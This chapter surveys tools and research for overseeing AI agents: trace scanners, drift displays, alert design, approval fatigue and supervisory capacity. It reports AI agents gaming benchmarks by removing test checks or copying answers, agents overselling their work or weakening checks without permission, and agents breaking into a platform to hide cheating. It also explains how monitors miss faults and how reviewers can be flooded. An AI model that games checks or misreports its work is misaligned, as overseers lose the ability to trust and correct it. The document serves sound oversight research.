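A control chart reduces part of a run to one number, but a display can also show the start of the run beside its current state and let the overseer judge the difference. This fits the photograph experiments, in which people who had missed a slow rotation noticed at once when the picture jumped back to its starting view.

The simplest way to make drift visible is to keep the original instruction on the screen. Someone who returns to the test-suite run at 13:15 would then see "Keep every check" next to the message about retries. If the user has changed the instruction, the display should show what changed and when, so that nobody mistakes an approved change for drift. It should also show which parts of the instruction remain in the agent's context, because compaction may have removed others.

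Some researchers already build their own versions. One person whom Suh and colleagues interviewed kept the research goals and preferred methods in a file that the agent had to consult at every review. Another built a graph of tasks in which each task could be checked against the specification it came from. Both arrangements preserve the goal through a long run, but the first relies on the agent to compare its work with the file, and an agent that has drifted may judge its own work generously.

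An overseer can also compare the agent's first plan with its current one, as programmers compare two versions of a file. In the test-suite run, the comparison might show "1,240 tests, no retries, all results fresh" beside "1,204 tests, one retry, 850 stored results". But the comparison can include only what somebody recorded at the start. If the first plan didn't mention retries, a program comparing the two texts would report the retry as an addition, and the overseer would have to decide whether it matters.

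The trend lines suggested for the test-suite agent could become a row of small charts, with another for edits outside the named files. Each chart should show the fixed baseline and the normal range, and plot the measure in its ordinary units. If the cumulative sum is included at all, it should be in the background, because a developer will understand "nine tests passed only on a retry" but not "S = 5.5".

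Goal-tracking interfaces, two of which Suh and colleagues describe, make the comparison in words. OnGoal gives people feedback during a conversation on how well a language model is keeping to their goals, and OrchVis displays the goals of a group of agents and tracks progress toward each one. Such labels can follow goals that are hard to quantify, like making an argument more persuasive, but they depend on a judgment about each step or reply. If the judge compares each reply only with the previous one, it is using a rolling baseline and can miss drift, as in the worked example.

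### An automatic audit

AgentGUI, the cartoon-office interface, uses a language model as an automatic manager to compare an agent's work with its task. The manager splits the task into criteria, searches the trace and the agent's files for evidence, and judges whether each criterion is met. If something is missing, it sends the agent the report with an instruction to continue.

Zhao and colleagues tested this as a way to prevent drift. Agents built on four small models had to work through a made-up patient chart of 98 files and produce 15 documents. A program checked whether the documents existed. When any were missing, the manager audited the work once and the agent tried again:

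| Size of the agent's model, in billions of parameters | Completion before the audit | Completion after the audit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10% | 26% |
| 2 | 54% | 70% |
| 4 | 44% | 78% |
| 9 | 92% | 98% |

With 50 runs for each model, the improvement is substantial, and the manager accounted for no more than 1% of the tokens. But the researchers use "drift" to mean missing deliverables, and an agent can fail to produce a document without having drifted. For example, the 4-billion-parameter model often tried to save files in a location that its sandbox blocked, which the audit helped it correct. The scoring program also didn't check what the documents said, so an agent could have earned full marks even if its standards fell steadily during the run.

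The experiment had no comparison group in which the agents got only a second attempt, or a message to check that all 15 documents were there. Some of the improvement may have come from the extra attempt rather than from the audit's findings. The experiment still supports checking a finished run against a list of what the user asked for, which is useful even if it catches few cases of drift.

None of the drift-detection tests described here, including that experiment, gave people a drift chart of an agent's run and measured whether they noticed the drift sooner, or at all. Fernandez scored monitoring programs, as did He and colleagues, and the goal-drift experiments scored the agents themselves. The closest evidence with people is the ethylene plant comparison, in which trend lines were only one of many changes to the displays. The arithmetic shows that a fixed baseline can reveal drift that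 a rolling one hides, but these studies didn't test whether an overseer with other work to do would look at the chart, believe it and read the right part of the trace.

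## Summaries, searches and flags written by AI

A chart can show an overseer which hour of a run to examine, but somebody still has to read that part of the trace. Language models can do much of this reading by summarizing a run, searching it for a particular behavior and flagging steps that a person should check. They do this well when told exactly what to look for, but much less well otherwise.

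### How a model reads a trace for a person

The simplest scanners look for fixed text, such as "permission denied". They cost almost nothing to run, but they miss whatever their author didn't anticipate. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a scan for text patterns missed 77% of the unsafe actions in the agent runs it searched.

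A scanner that uses a language model first splits the trace into parts, because models tend to miss details in long texts. It might divide the test-suite run into ten parts of 50 steps. It then sends each part to the model with a question, such as "Does the agent remove, skip or weaken any test?" The model returns a label, a short explanation and the number of the supporting entry, which the viewer turns into a link. Another call to the model then groups similar answers, so the overseer sees "retries added" and "tests moved" instead of a long list of notes.

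Splitting makes slow changes harder to find. The entries with 1,240 and 1,204 tests would fall in different parts, so no single call would include both numbers. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found a similar weakness in an AI judge that reviewed conversations with an ordering agent for food and drink brands in Southeast Asia. It caught only about a fifth of the problems that people found by reading the conversations, and it did worse on problems that spanned more turns. A scanner for drift therefore needs the original instruction and a few running totals with every part.

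### Seven steps from a question to a tested scanner

Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the AI testing group METR and several other organizations have published a procedure for building scanners. In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) illustrate it with Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges on which agents had scored unexpectedly badly:

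| Step | What the researchers did |
|---|---|
| 1. Define the purpose | Asked whether the low scores could be trusted |
| 2. Prepare the logs | Removed incomplete runs and put the rest in a database |
| 3. Explore them | Read low-scoring runs and saw agents declining to continue |
| 4. Refine the question | Asked how often agents refuse, openly or by avoiding the task |
| 5. Develop the scanner | Defined four labels: no refusal, partial, indirect and critical |
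| 6. Validate it | Compared its labels with a person's |
| 7. Use the results | Counted refusals by model |

In the third step, a search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few refusals but missed those worded differently. The first version of the language-model scanner sometimes continued the hacking challenge instead of grading it, so the researchers clarified its instructions. They advise having the model explain its reasoning before it gives a label, and requiring it to cite the relevant passage, because scanners sometimes report things that aren't in the trace.

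On 400 validation samples, the finished scanner had an F1 score of 0.998 for detecting whether an agent had refused at all. F1 combines *precision*, the share of flags that are right, with *recall*, the share of real cases that the scanner flags. The scanner chose the correct one of the four labels 99.0% of the time. The paper names GPT-5 as the scanning model but gives these scores for Claude Sonnet 4, so it isn't clear which model produced them.

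Refusals are also easier to recognize than most faults, and one researcher supplied all the human labels. A scanner can agree almost perfectly with its human labels and still use too narrow a definition. When the researchers reviewed the results, they noticed that some agents had given up while claiming a challenge was impossible, so they widened the definition of indirect refusal to include this.

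A scanner's precision may also be lower in use than in validation. Dubois and colleagues recommend including enough examples of every label, which makes faults more common in the validation set than in ordinary runs. Suppose a scanner catches 95% of faults and wrongly flags 5% of sound runs. Its flags will be right 95% of the time if half the validation runs are faulty, but only about 28% of the time if 2% of ordinary runs are faulty.

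### Inspect Scout and Docent

AISI built Inspect Scout with the company Meridian Labs to run scanners over thousands of traces at once. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* lists ready-made scanners for refusals, for signs that an agent knows it is being tested, and for attempts to use missing tools. Users can write their own scanners in a few lines of code. Each result comes with an explanation that links to the messages it refers to.

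Reviewers can also use the software's label editor to mark a scanner's answer as right or wrong while reading the trace. According to Meridian Labs' *Workflow*, the summary screen reports *balanced accuracy*, the average of the scanner's accuracy on faulty runs and on sound ones. This is sensible when faults are rare, because if 2% of runs are faulty, a scanner that never flags anything has an ordinary accuracy of 98% but a balanced accuracy of 50%.

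Docent, built by the nonprofit lab Transluce, began as a search tool. A user described a behavior, a model looked for it in every run, and the software sorted the matches into clusters. Transluce no longer recommends this as the main way to use Docent. Users now describe what they want to learn to a coding agent, which writes an *analysis plan*.

A plan alternates between query steps, which select data and return a table, and reading steps, which send each row to a language model. In Transluce's example, a query selects 100 runs, the model reads each one separately, and a final call groups the 100 answers. The final call receives only those answers, so it can't recover anything the earlier calls left out.

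Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) warns that coding agents that analyze traces can misread data or choose examples that support a misleading story, and that their final reports don't reveal it. Transluce's analysis plans instead show every query, prompt and result, and users can require their own approval before a reading step runs. In a demonstration that looked for cheating on a programming benchmark, the first query selected 200 successful runs, so anyone reading the plan can see that the analysis would miss cheating in failed runs.

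### Broken tests, cheating and false reports

Some of the most useful findings have been about the benchmarks used to test agents. Transluce used an early version of Docent on the InterCode benchmark and found that agents were calling software packages that weren't installed. Adding the packages raised GPT-4o's success rate from 68.6% to 78%, so some of its apparent weakness had come from the test environment.

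AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* describes a similar problem in 6,390 attempts at hacking challenges by agents based on nine models. One agent refused 10% of the time, another triggered its provider's policy filter in 30% of attempts, and several others often gave up on difficult tasks. A pass rate doesn't distinguish these failures from those caused by a lack of skill.

Scanners also find cases where an agent succeeded by cheating. In late 2025, CAISI gave each trace to three reviewer models with a list of known ways to cheat and an "other" category. Each model rated its confidence from 1 to 10 and cited the relevant messages, and CAISI reported cases with an average confidence of 5 or more. According to NIST, CAISI's parent agency, the system became more reliable when it also received each task's intended solution.

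People confirmed every successful case of cheating that CAISI reported. On Cybench, GPT-5 found a published answer online three times and OpenAI's o3 did so once. In a set of 498 software repair tasks, o3 twice looked up how someone else had fixed the bug. Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, passed five tasks by removing checks from the code or writing special cases for the tests. In a third benchmark, GPT-4o was supposed to stop a server by exploiting a particular software flaw, but flooded it with random data instead. CAISI acknowledges that its reviewers may have missed other cases.

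These tools also work on ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* covers 8,600 real coding sessions. In the public part of the data, 1.8% of sessions contained a severe case of overselling, in which the agent made its work sound more complete or better tested than it was. Another 1.9% contained severe cases of weakening the checks on its work without permission. In one session, an agent asked the user 16 questions through a broken tool, received only empty replies, and recorded decisions that the user never made.

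The researchers spot-checked severe flags and had a second model argue against each one. Both checks remove false alarms but can't reveal problems that were never flagged. The main safeguard against missed problems was a small set of hand-labeled sessions, so the true rates could be higher.

### Finding the step where a run went wrong

A flag saves an overseer more time if it points to the right step. The TRAIL benchmark (Deshpande et al., 2025) tests this with 148 traces in which people marked 841 errors of 21 kinds. The traces come from agents answering research questions and from coding agents, whose traces are markedly longer, according to *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026).

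The newest results on TRAIL come from *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, in which Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) compared TRAIL's original method with a more thorough checker called Sauron. Both used the model GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Traces | Method | Errors located | Errors located and correctly named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research questions | TRAIL's judge | 55% | 22% |
| Research questions | Sauron | 73% | 44% |
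| Coding | TRAIL's judge | 21% | 4% |
| Coding | Sauron | 43% | 10% |

These are hit rates, so they don't show how many sound steps each method flagged. Even low scores can beat guessing. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that always naming the middle step was right for 10% of the research traces and 3% of the coding traces. GPT-4o, a much older model, never named exactly the right step.

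Rahman and colleagues built a larger benchmark, TRAVERSE, from 1,423 agent runs. Annotators marked the first mistake in each failed run, and six models then tried to find it. The best located it in 26.8% of software engineering runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs. When answers within three steps of the mistake counted as correct, the best scores rose to about half. An answer that close would still be useful to a person who reads the surrounding entries. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), the best method found the critical step 34% of the time on average across seven sets of runs.

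The models in TRAVERSE were also poor at the easier question of whether a run had failed at all. The false alarms and d′ values below follow from the published precision and recall for 600 software engineering runs:

| Model | Failed runs flagged, of 306 | Sound runs flagged, of 294 | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 251 | 161 | 0.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 216 | 142 | 0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97 | 50 | 0.5 |

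GPT-5.5 flagged far more runs than Claude Opus 4.6 but was only slightly better at telling failed runs from sound ones. The best F1 score for computer-use runs was 88%, but a program that flagged every run would have scored 86%, because three quarters of those runs had failed.

Newer models may well do better. Training also helps, since Rahman and colleagues trained a small model, Scout (unrelated to Inspect Scout), that located first mistakes more accurately than the much larger models. But a better model can't solve every case, because in about 43% of failed runs the failure built up gradually, with no single turning point.

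Scanners do much better when they have a precise requirement to check. Sanayei and colleagues planted 637 faults in runs of a personal assistant and paired each with a sound version. The scanner Sauron, given a list of criteria and access to the assistant's files as well as the trace, caught 97% of the faults and wrongly flagged 2% of the sound versions. The best rival that had the full trace caught 84% and wrongly flagged 13%. The faults came from 13 prepared types, so the figures are little evidence of how well scanners would catch kinds of fault that nobody has thought of.

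### Faults that nobody asked about

A summary or search can be accurate and still leave out what matters. A summary of the test-suite run might say that the agent reused stored results and moved slow tests to a nightly job. That is true, but it doesn't mention the missing schedule or the configuration files. A scanner that searches for skipped tests would probably flag the nightly job but not the configuration files.

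Models can overlook a fault even when shown the step that contains it. In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) showed Claude Opus 4.6 a step in which an agent searched a project's history, which contained the answer to its task. The model called this "a routine investigation step". It recognized the problem only after they gave it a report describing this form of cheating.

Hodoscope is a tool that looks for unusual behavior without being given a particular fault to find. A language model summarizes each action in general terms, and the program places similar actions close together on a map. It then colors the areas where one group of runs has more actions than the others. The groups might be different agents doing the same tasks. A person opens a few actions in each colored area and decides whether they are a problem.

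On a programming benchmark called Commit0, the map showed that one model searched the project history unusually often. It had been copying the original code. After the benchmark's maintainers removed the history, that model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four others lost about 12 points each.

Zhong and colleagues estimate that a reviewer choosing actions at random would have to examine 6 to 23 times as many as one using Hodoscope before finding the first real problem. The estimate comes from a simulation in which a program recognized the bad actions, and the researchers did the human reviewing themselves. The method needs several groups to compare, so it wouldn't help the developer with a single test-suite run or find a fault that every group shares.

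### A reader with the agent's blind spots

A model that reads an agent's trace may make the same mistakes as the agent. If the agent treats an untested assumption as obvious, a similar model may do the same. Dubois and colleagues cite research in which AI graders sometimes favored their own outputs or those of similar models.

The agent's explanations can also mislead the reader. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) planted errors in 416 runs of agents working with patient records. Showing the LLM judges the agent's reasoning didn't improve their overall performance, and it lowered their detection of misreported clinical values by 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. But judges that saw only the final answer had too little information, and wrongly flagged 56% of the correct runs.

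In the test-suite run, an AI reader that sees the message "some database tests fail at random" may repeat that explanation as fact. A second AI reader that gets only the test results could check whether the same tests fail every time.

People may also stop reading the trace once they have a summary, as they stop checking other machines that are usually right. Sometimes they have little choice. After OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026, outside reviewers relied so heavily on AI to read the traces that their main analyst jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation". iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating* reports that the reviewers used about $400,000 of computing credits in six days.

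### Citations, random samples and second scanners

The usual safeguard against a wrong summary is to link each claim to its source. Sauron also checks the links automatically. One model searches the trace and proposes claims, citing a location for each. A separate program retrieves the cited passage and compares exact values. For example, it rejects a claim that a lookup returned $200 if the record shows $250. Claims that need interpretation go to a model that sees only the claim and the passage, so the first model's reasoning can't affect its judgment.

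Turning off this verification lowered Sauron's F1 score from 0.96 to 0.93, while removing its access to the trace lowered the score by 0.15. Access to the trace therefore mattered more than checking the citations. Checking citations also can't detect what a summary left out.

To find what a scanner missed, a person has to read some of the traces it didn't flag, as Dubois and colleagues recommend. Suppose a scanner clears 1,000 runs, and an overseer reads 60 of them at random and finds no fault. At 95% confidence, the upper limit on faulty runs is still almost 50 of the 1,000. The overseer would have to read about 260 to lower that limit to ten.

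This calculation assumes that the overseer notices every fault in the runs they read. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people fixed 39% of silent defects. If the overseer noticed only that share of faults, the first limit would rise from almost 5% of the runs to about 12%. Reading runs at random is still worthwhile because it can reveal a kind of fault that nobody has written a question for.

Using several scanners helps most if they make different mistakes. Three scanners that each miss 30% of faults would together miss only 2.7% if their misses were independent, but still 30% if they all missed the same ones. Averaging their scores reduces false alarms but can hide a problem that only one scanner detects. If one of CAISI's three reviewers gave a confidence of 10 and the others gave 1, the average would be 4, below the reporting threshold.

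A checker that uses a different method is less likely to repeat a language model's mistakes than a second language model is. In the clinical study, the benchmark's grader accepted all 38 runs in which the agent had skipped a required laboratory check. Language models combined with a rule-based checker that had the full patient record caught 97% of the planted errors. For the test-suite agent, the equivalent of the rule-based checker is a small program that counts the tests.

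Of these safeguards, citations have been tested most directly with people, and the results aren't very encouraging. In the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people given a cited account of a web agent's work still missed nearly half of the wrong answers and rarely opened the full trace. The tests of Sauron and of the clinical checkers measured how many faults the software caught, but didn't include an overseer who had to act on the flags. Dubois and colleagues recommend reading unflagged traces, but they don't measure how many more faults people find that way.

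## Alerts and approval requests

A scanner's flag can reach the overseer as an alert or an approval request. An alert warns that something may be wrong but lets the agent keep working, while an approval request stops the agent until a person answers. Both are forms of *escalation*, in which an agent or an automatic check hands a decision to a person. Every escalation takes up some of that person's attention, and when faults are rare, most of that attention goes to false alarms.

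### Why most alerts are false

Suppose that 10 of 10,000 steps contain a fault, and that a detector catches 90% of faults and wrongly flags 2% of sound steps. It will raise 9 true alerts and about 200 false ones, so only about 4% of its alerts will be real. Catching every fault would barely help, because nearly all the alerts come from the 9,990 sound steps:

| Detector | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
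|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 2% | 9 | 200 | 4% |
| Catches 100%, wrongly flags 2% | 10 | 200 | 5% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.2% | 9 | 20 | 31% |
| Claude Code's fast filter alone | 9 | 849 | 1% |
| Claude Code's filter and second check | 8 | 40 | 17% |

The last two rows apply error rates from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* to the same 10,000 steps. Auto mode replaces most approval requests with an automatic check. A fast filter first answers yes or no to each risky type of action, and a slower check reasons about whatever the filter flagged. The slower check removes most of the false alarms but increases the number of dangerous actions that get through. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 tool calls by its own employees, but measured misses on only 52 real dangerous actions. The two stages together missed 17% of them, and with so few cases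 the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

Even the full check would send a person about five false alerts for every real one. Anthropic therefore sends each objection back to the agent, which usually finds another way to do the job. A person has to step in only after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in one session.

### What process plants learned about alarms

Staff at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, faced a barrage of alarms in the five hours before an explosion and fires there on 24 July 1994, according to *Why is alarm management an issue?*, a page by HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator. In 1999, the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA) published a guide to alarm systems that became a standard reference and reached its fourth edition in 2024, according to Operations Engineer's *EEMUA releases guidance on industrial alarm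 systems* (2024). At the guide's recommended rate, the refinery staff would have received about 30 alarms in those five hours.

Real plants have often been far above that rate. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) compares the recommendations with typical figures from industry:

| | Recommended | Oil and gas | Petrochemicals | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per day | 144 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
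| Peak alarms in ten minutes | 10 | 220 | 180 | 350 |
| Alarms that stay on | 9 | 50 | 100 | 65 |
| Low, medium and high priority | 80%, 15%, 5% | 25%, 40%, 35% | 25%, 40%, 35% | 25%, 40%, 35% |

Under the recommended split, one alarm in twenty has high priority. If a third of all alarms have high priority, the label does little to help an operator decide where to start.

An *alarm flood* occurs when alarms arrive faster than the operator can deal with them. The Institution of Chemical Engineers gives the example of a flood that starts when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when fewer than five do. The Energy Institute warns that at ten alarms a minute, operators soon abandon the alarm list and try to solve the problem without it. Before explosions killed two people at an Australian gas plant in 1998, its operators routinely ignored alarms. They were getting 300 to 400 a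 day, and one incident had produced 8,500.

The exact limits have less research behind them than the table might suggest. Chemical Engineering, a trade magazine, reports a maximum manageable rate of 12 alarms an hour, twice EEMUA's recommended average, and notes that the published targets still need to be validated by research on operators. Slaugenhaupt's *From managing to optimizing alarms* argues that choosing the right alarms matters more than reaching a particular number, and recommends the American standard, ISA-18.2, as a guide.

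A limit on the alert rate isn't enough. If the 10,000 steps in the detector example came from 20 consecutive runs like the test-suite job, the 209 alerts would arrive at fewer than two an hour. That rate would satisfy any of these standards, yet 96% of the alerts would be false. A team that oversees agents should also track the share of alerts that led someone to make a change.

A few bad alarms often cause most of the load. In one petrochemical plant that the Energy Institute describes, nine alarms produced 85% of the activity, and one of them went off 921 times in a week. Engineers can fix such an alarm with a *deadband*, which keeps it from sounding again until the reading has moved well back inside its limit. Operators can also *shelve* an alarm, which silences it for a while. Instrumentation Tools' *Alarm System Management* warns that a plant then needs a way to make sure the alarm comes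 back when it matters again.

Many users of coding agents silence approval requests without any such safeguard. By June 2026, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of these rules allowed any command that starts a given programming language, such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything. A developer might add such a rule to save time one afternoon and still have it months later.

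### Too many alerts or too few

Psychologists distinguish *compliance*, acting when an alarm sounds, from *reliance*, assuming all is well when it is silent. One would expect false alarms to weaken compliance and missed faults to weaken reliance.

False alarms can make people lose trust in an aid, and they may then stop relying on it at all. According to a safety handbook quoted by the Energy Institute, operators who get too many alarms come to disregard many of them and may even disable the devices that produce them. This is an argument against adding a sensitive detector just in case it catches something.

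Relying too much on alerts is also dangerous. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) cites a 1999 flight-simulator experiment by Skitka and colleagues in which people with an automated aid missed 41% of the events that the aid failed to report, compared with 3% for people without an aid. An overseer who gets used to alerts may likewise stop checking anything that hasn't triggered one. The test-suite agent's stored results would raise no alert, because every test still passes.

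### How often people approve

Anthropic reports that users accept 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. The approval rate alone doesn't show whether users read the requests, since a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 97% were safe. Users reject 39% of Claude's plans, so they seem to examine some requests, though a plan also contains more to disagree with than a single command.

Planting a dangerous request is a better test of human approval. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment, where one permission request per session showed a clearly dangerous command instead of a routine one. Approving it ran nothing harmful. The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), while an automatic check blocked 937 (89%). The testers blocked about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

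People also added little to what the check caught. They blocked six of the 116 commands it let through. A person who approves requests this way would be a weak backup to the software.

The testers had no code of their own to lose, and people may be more careful with their employer's database. The later decline may not be due to fatigue, because those who got through 50 requests may have been clicking quickly from the start. The experiment didn't measure how many safe commands either side would have blocked. Anthropic was testing its own product and used the result to justify making auto mode the default. Still, the gap is so large that these weaknesses are unlikely to explain all of it.

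Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker because users chose between manual approval and auto mode themselves, and they may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

### From approving to interrupting

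As people gain experience with an agent, they more often let it run without manual approval, but they also interrupt it more often. In its February 2026 usage study, Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns (the agent's work between starting and stopping) that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%.

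People most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). The next most common reason was that the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Anthropic interprets the pattern as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary.

That is plausible, but the data can't show whether people interrupted in time or how many faults they let pass. Experienced users may also give the agent harder work, which needs more correction. Someone asked to approve every action has less need to interrupt, because they can refuse the request.

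The agent can also ask for help. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were requests for approval. These questions help when the agent detects its own uncertainty, but it may not do so if it has drifted from its task or made a mistake without noticing.

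### Attention as a budget

If every request costs attention, asking about more actions can make oversight worse. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, builds a simple model of this. A reviewer judges the first C requests perfectly and then becomes less reliable with each further one:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of requests so far and r is the chance that the reviewer stops a dangerous action. Suppose that C is 25 and that a dangerous command follows 60 routine ones. If the system requests approval for every command, the dangerous one is request 61, and the reviewer has a 28% chance of stopping it. If the system requests approval for only a quarter of the routine commands, the dangerous one is request 16, and the reviewer is certain to stop it.

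Asking less has a cost too, because the system may fail to ask about the dangerous command at all. Turan looked for the best balance using 125 actions that a coding agent might propose. A language model scored the risk of the harder ones, and a threshold decided which to send to the reviewer:

| Requests before fatigue (C) | Best share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through when asking about everything |
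|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In the model, an attacker could also hide a harmful command among harmless ones that use up the reviewer's attention. When the system asked for approval on 88% of routine actions, an attack with 50 harmless commands had a 40% chance of success. When it asked for approval on 26%, the attack needed about 100 commands to have any chance.

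No people took part in the study. The fatigue curve is an assumption, and Turan acknowledges that the result follows directly from it. The three reviewers who judged which actions were risky were language models playing different characters, and they agreed only moderately. Two thirds of the actions were dangerous, far more than in normal use, so the percentages in the table don't show how often a real system should request approval.

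Anthropic's testers blocked fewer commands late in a session, as the model would predict. But they blocked only about 17% at the start, rather than 100%, so fewer requests alone would not have made them reliable reviewers.

### Check-ins that adjust to the developer

*Hedwig* describes a prototype coding agent that is selective about when it asks for a developer's attention. Most of the 21 developers its designers surveyed didn't want constant interruptions, but they also had reasons to keep overseeing the agent. Twelve worried about losing their understanding of the code, and ten worried about security flaws.

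Hedwig first applies the developer's fixed rules, such as never editing a production configuration file. A small statistical model then scores each remaining action on 13 features, including the size of the change and how often the developer has refused similar ones. In the demonstration, actions that scored above 0.90 went ahead silently. Those between 0.20 and 0.90 also went ahead but appeared in a list for review after the run. For those below 0.20, the agent stopped to check in with the developer and gave a short explanation. Each approval or refusal adjusts the model, and the developer can stop trusting the agent in one area, such as the program's public interface, without resetting everything.

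The designers tested Hedwig on 11 file changes, using invented histories of a cautious and a permissive developer. For the cautious developer, Hedwig checked in six times, including all four times an AI judge considered necessary. Claude Code, given similar preferences as written instructions, checked in at only two of those four. For the permissive developer, Hedwig checked in four times, though the judge considered none necessary. The designers ran each condition only once, and no developers used the system.

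Learning from approvals is also risky because, if people approve actions without reading them, the system may treat their inattention as trust and ask them even less often. Hedwig takes an approval rate of at least 90% as a sign that a developer wants fewer check-ins, and the average Claude Code user is already well above that rate. Hedwig also records how carefully a developer reviews changes, which might help it distinguish trust from inattention, but its evaluation used simulated developers and couldn't test this.

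### At once, at milestones or in batches

Designers have to weigh the drawbacks of interrupting somebody against those of waiting. *Hedwig* cites a study by Jieyu Zhou and colleagues (2026) in which 81% of 48 participants preferred checks during a task to a single check at the end. This preference doesn't show which timing catches more faults.

| Timing | Best for | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| At once | Actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting customer data | People start to approve without reading |
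| At a milestone | Choices that much later work will depend on, such as a plan | A fault waits until the next milestone |
| In a batch | Small changes that are easy to reverse | The agent builds more work on a fault |

In the test-suite run, the retry rule from 13:10 could wait for an hourly batch, where the overseer would see one line covering all the retries instead of an alert for each. Moving 36 tests at 14:40 breaks a stated requirement, so the overseer should hear about it before the agent does more work that depends on it. If the agent were about to delete those tests from the only copy of the project, it should stop at once.

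Batching approval requests reduces interruptions more than it reduces reading. A list of 50 unrelated requests still needs 50 decisions, and an overseer may well approve them all together. Grouping requests that have the same cause saves more effort, as long as the overseer can open the group and find any request that doesn't belong.

### What an alert should contain

According to HSE, every alarm should be relevant, have a defined response and leave enough time to carry it out. Instrumentation Tools' *Alarm system management procedures* adds that an alarm should identify the condition, the part of the plant affected, the action required and the priority. For the change at 14:40, an alert on the same principles might contain:

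| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| What changed | 36 of the 1,240 tests no longer run with the suite |
| Requirement affected | "Keep every check" (instruction at 09:00) |
| Evidence | Count from a separate program; link to the edit; no schedule found for the nightly job |
| Consequence | A bug that only these tests detect could go unnoticed; the edit is easy to undo |
| Choices | Restore the tests, or accept the nightly job and schedule it |
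| Time available | Before the agent merges the change |
| If nobody answers | The agent continues other work but can't merge |
| When the alert clears | All 1,240 tests run again, or the developer changes the requirement |

The requirement and the consequence should appear next to each other because the hard part is often deciding whether the user allowed this particular action. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, its automatic check detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorized by the user. For example, a request to "clean up" some proposed code doesn't authorize the agent to overwrite the project's history.

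The agent's own explanation should appear after the evidence and be labeled as the agent's. Anthropic removes the agent's messages and tool results from the input to its check on actions, partly to keep the agent's arguments from influencing the decision. Including them made the check worse at catching dangerous actions. A person may still need some of the tool results to understand the situation.

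No experiment has tested an alert like this one, and even a well-worded alert can fail. In Anthropic's study, most testers approved dangerous commands that were in plain view. The rule for what the agent does when nobody answers therefore matters as much as the wording. When Claude Code runs with no way to ask the user, it ends the process once the number of blocked actions reaches a limit. For a six-hour job, it would usually be better to hold back only the disputed change and let the agent continue with work that doesn't depend on it.

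## Watching many agents at once

The rule for unanswered requests matters more when one person oversees several agents, because that person is often busy with another agent. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 14 experienced developers, most of whom ran two to four coding agents at a time. They usually started a second agent to have something to do while waiting for the first. Agents' questions and errors needed the quickest response but were also what the developers most often missed. They occasionally found that an agent had been idle, waiting for an answer.

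### The fan-out formula

Researchers who study robots and drones use the term *fan-out* for the number of machines one person can supervise without neglecting any. The basic formula uses neglect time, which is how long a machine can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level, and interaction time, which is how long the person needs to restore it.

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

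If an agent can work for 20 minutes unattended and then needs 4 minutes of attention, fan-out is 20/4 + 1 = 6. Each agent needs attention for 4 minutes of every 24-minute cycle, so six agents fill the person's time completely.

That leaves no slack. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which people did significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. In the example, four agents would keep the person busy 67% of the time, and five would keep them busy 83% of the time.

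Cummings and Mitchell also add the time that a machine spends waiting for the person:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + wait time) + 1

If each agent waits two minutes per contact, fan-out drops to 20/(4 + 2) + 1, or about four. An agent may wait because the person is dealing with another one or hasn't noticed that it needs help. Waiting doesn't take up the person's time, but the formula includes it because the agent performs badly in the meantime. The result is meant as an upper limit rather than a forecast.

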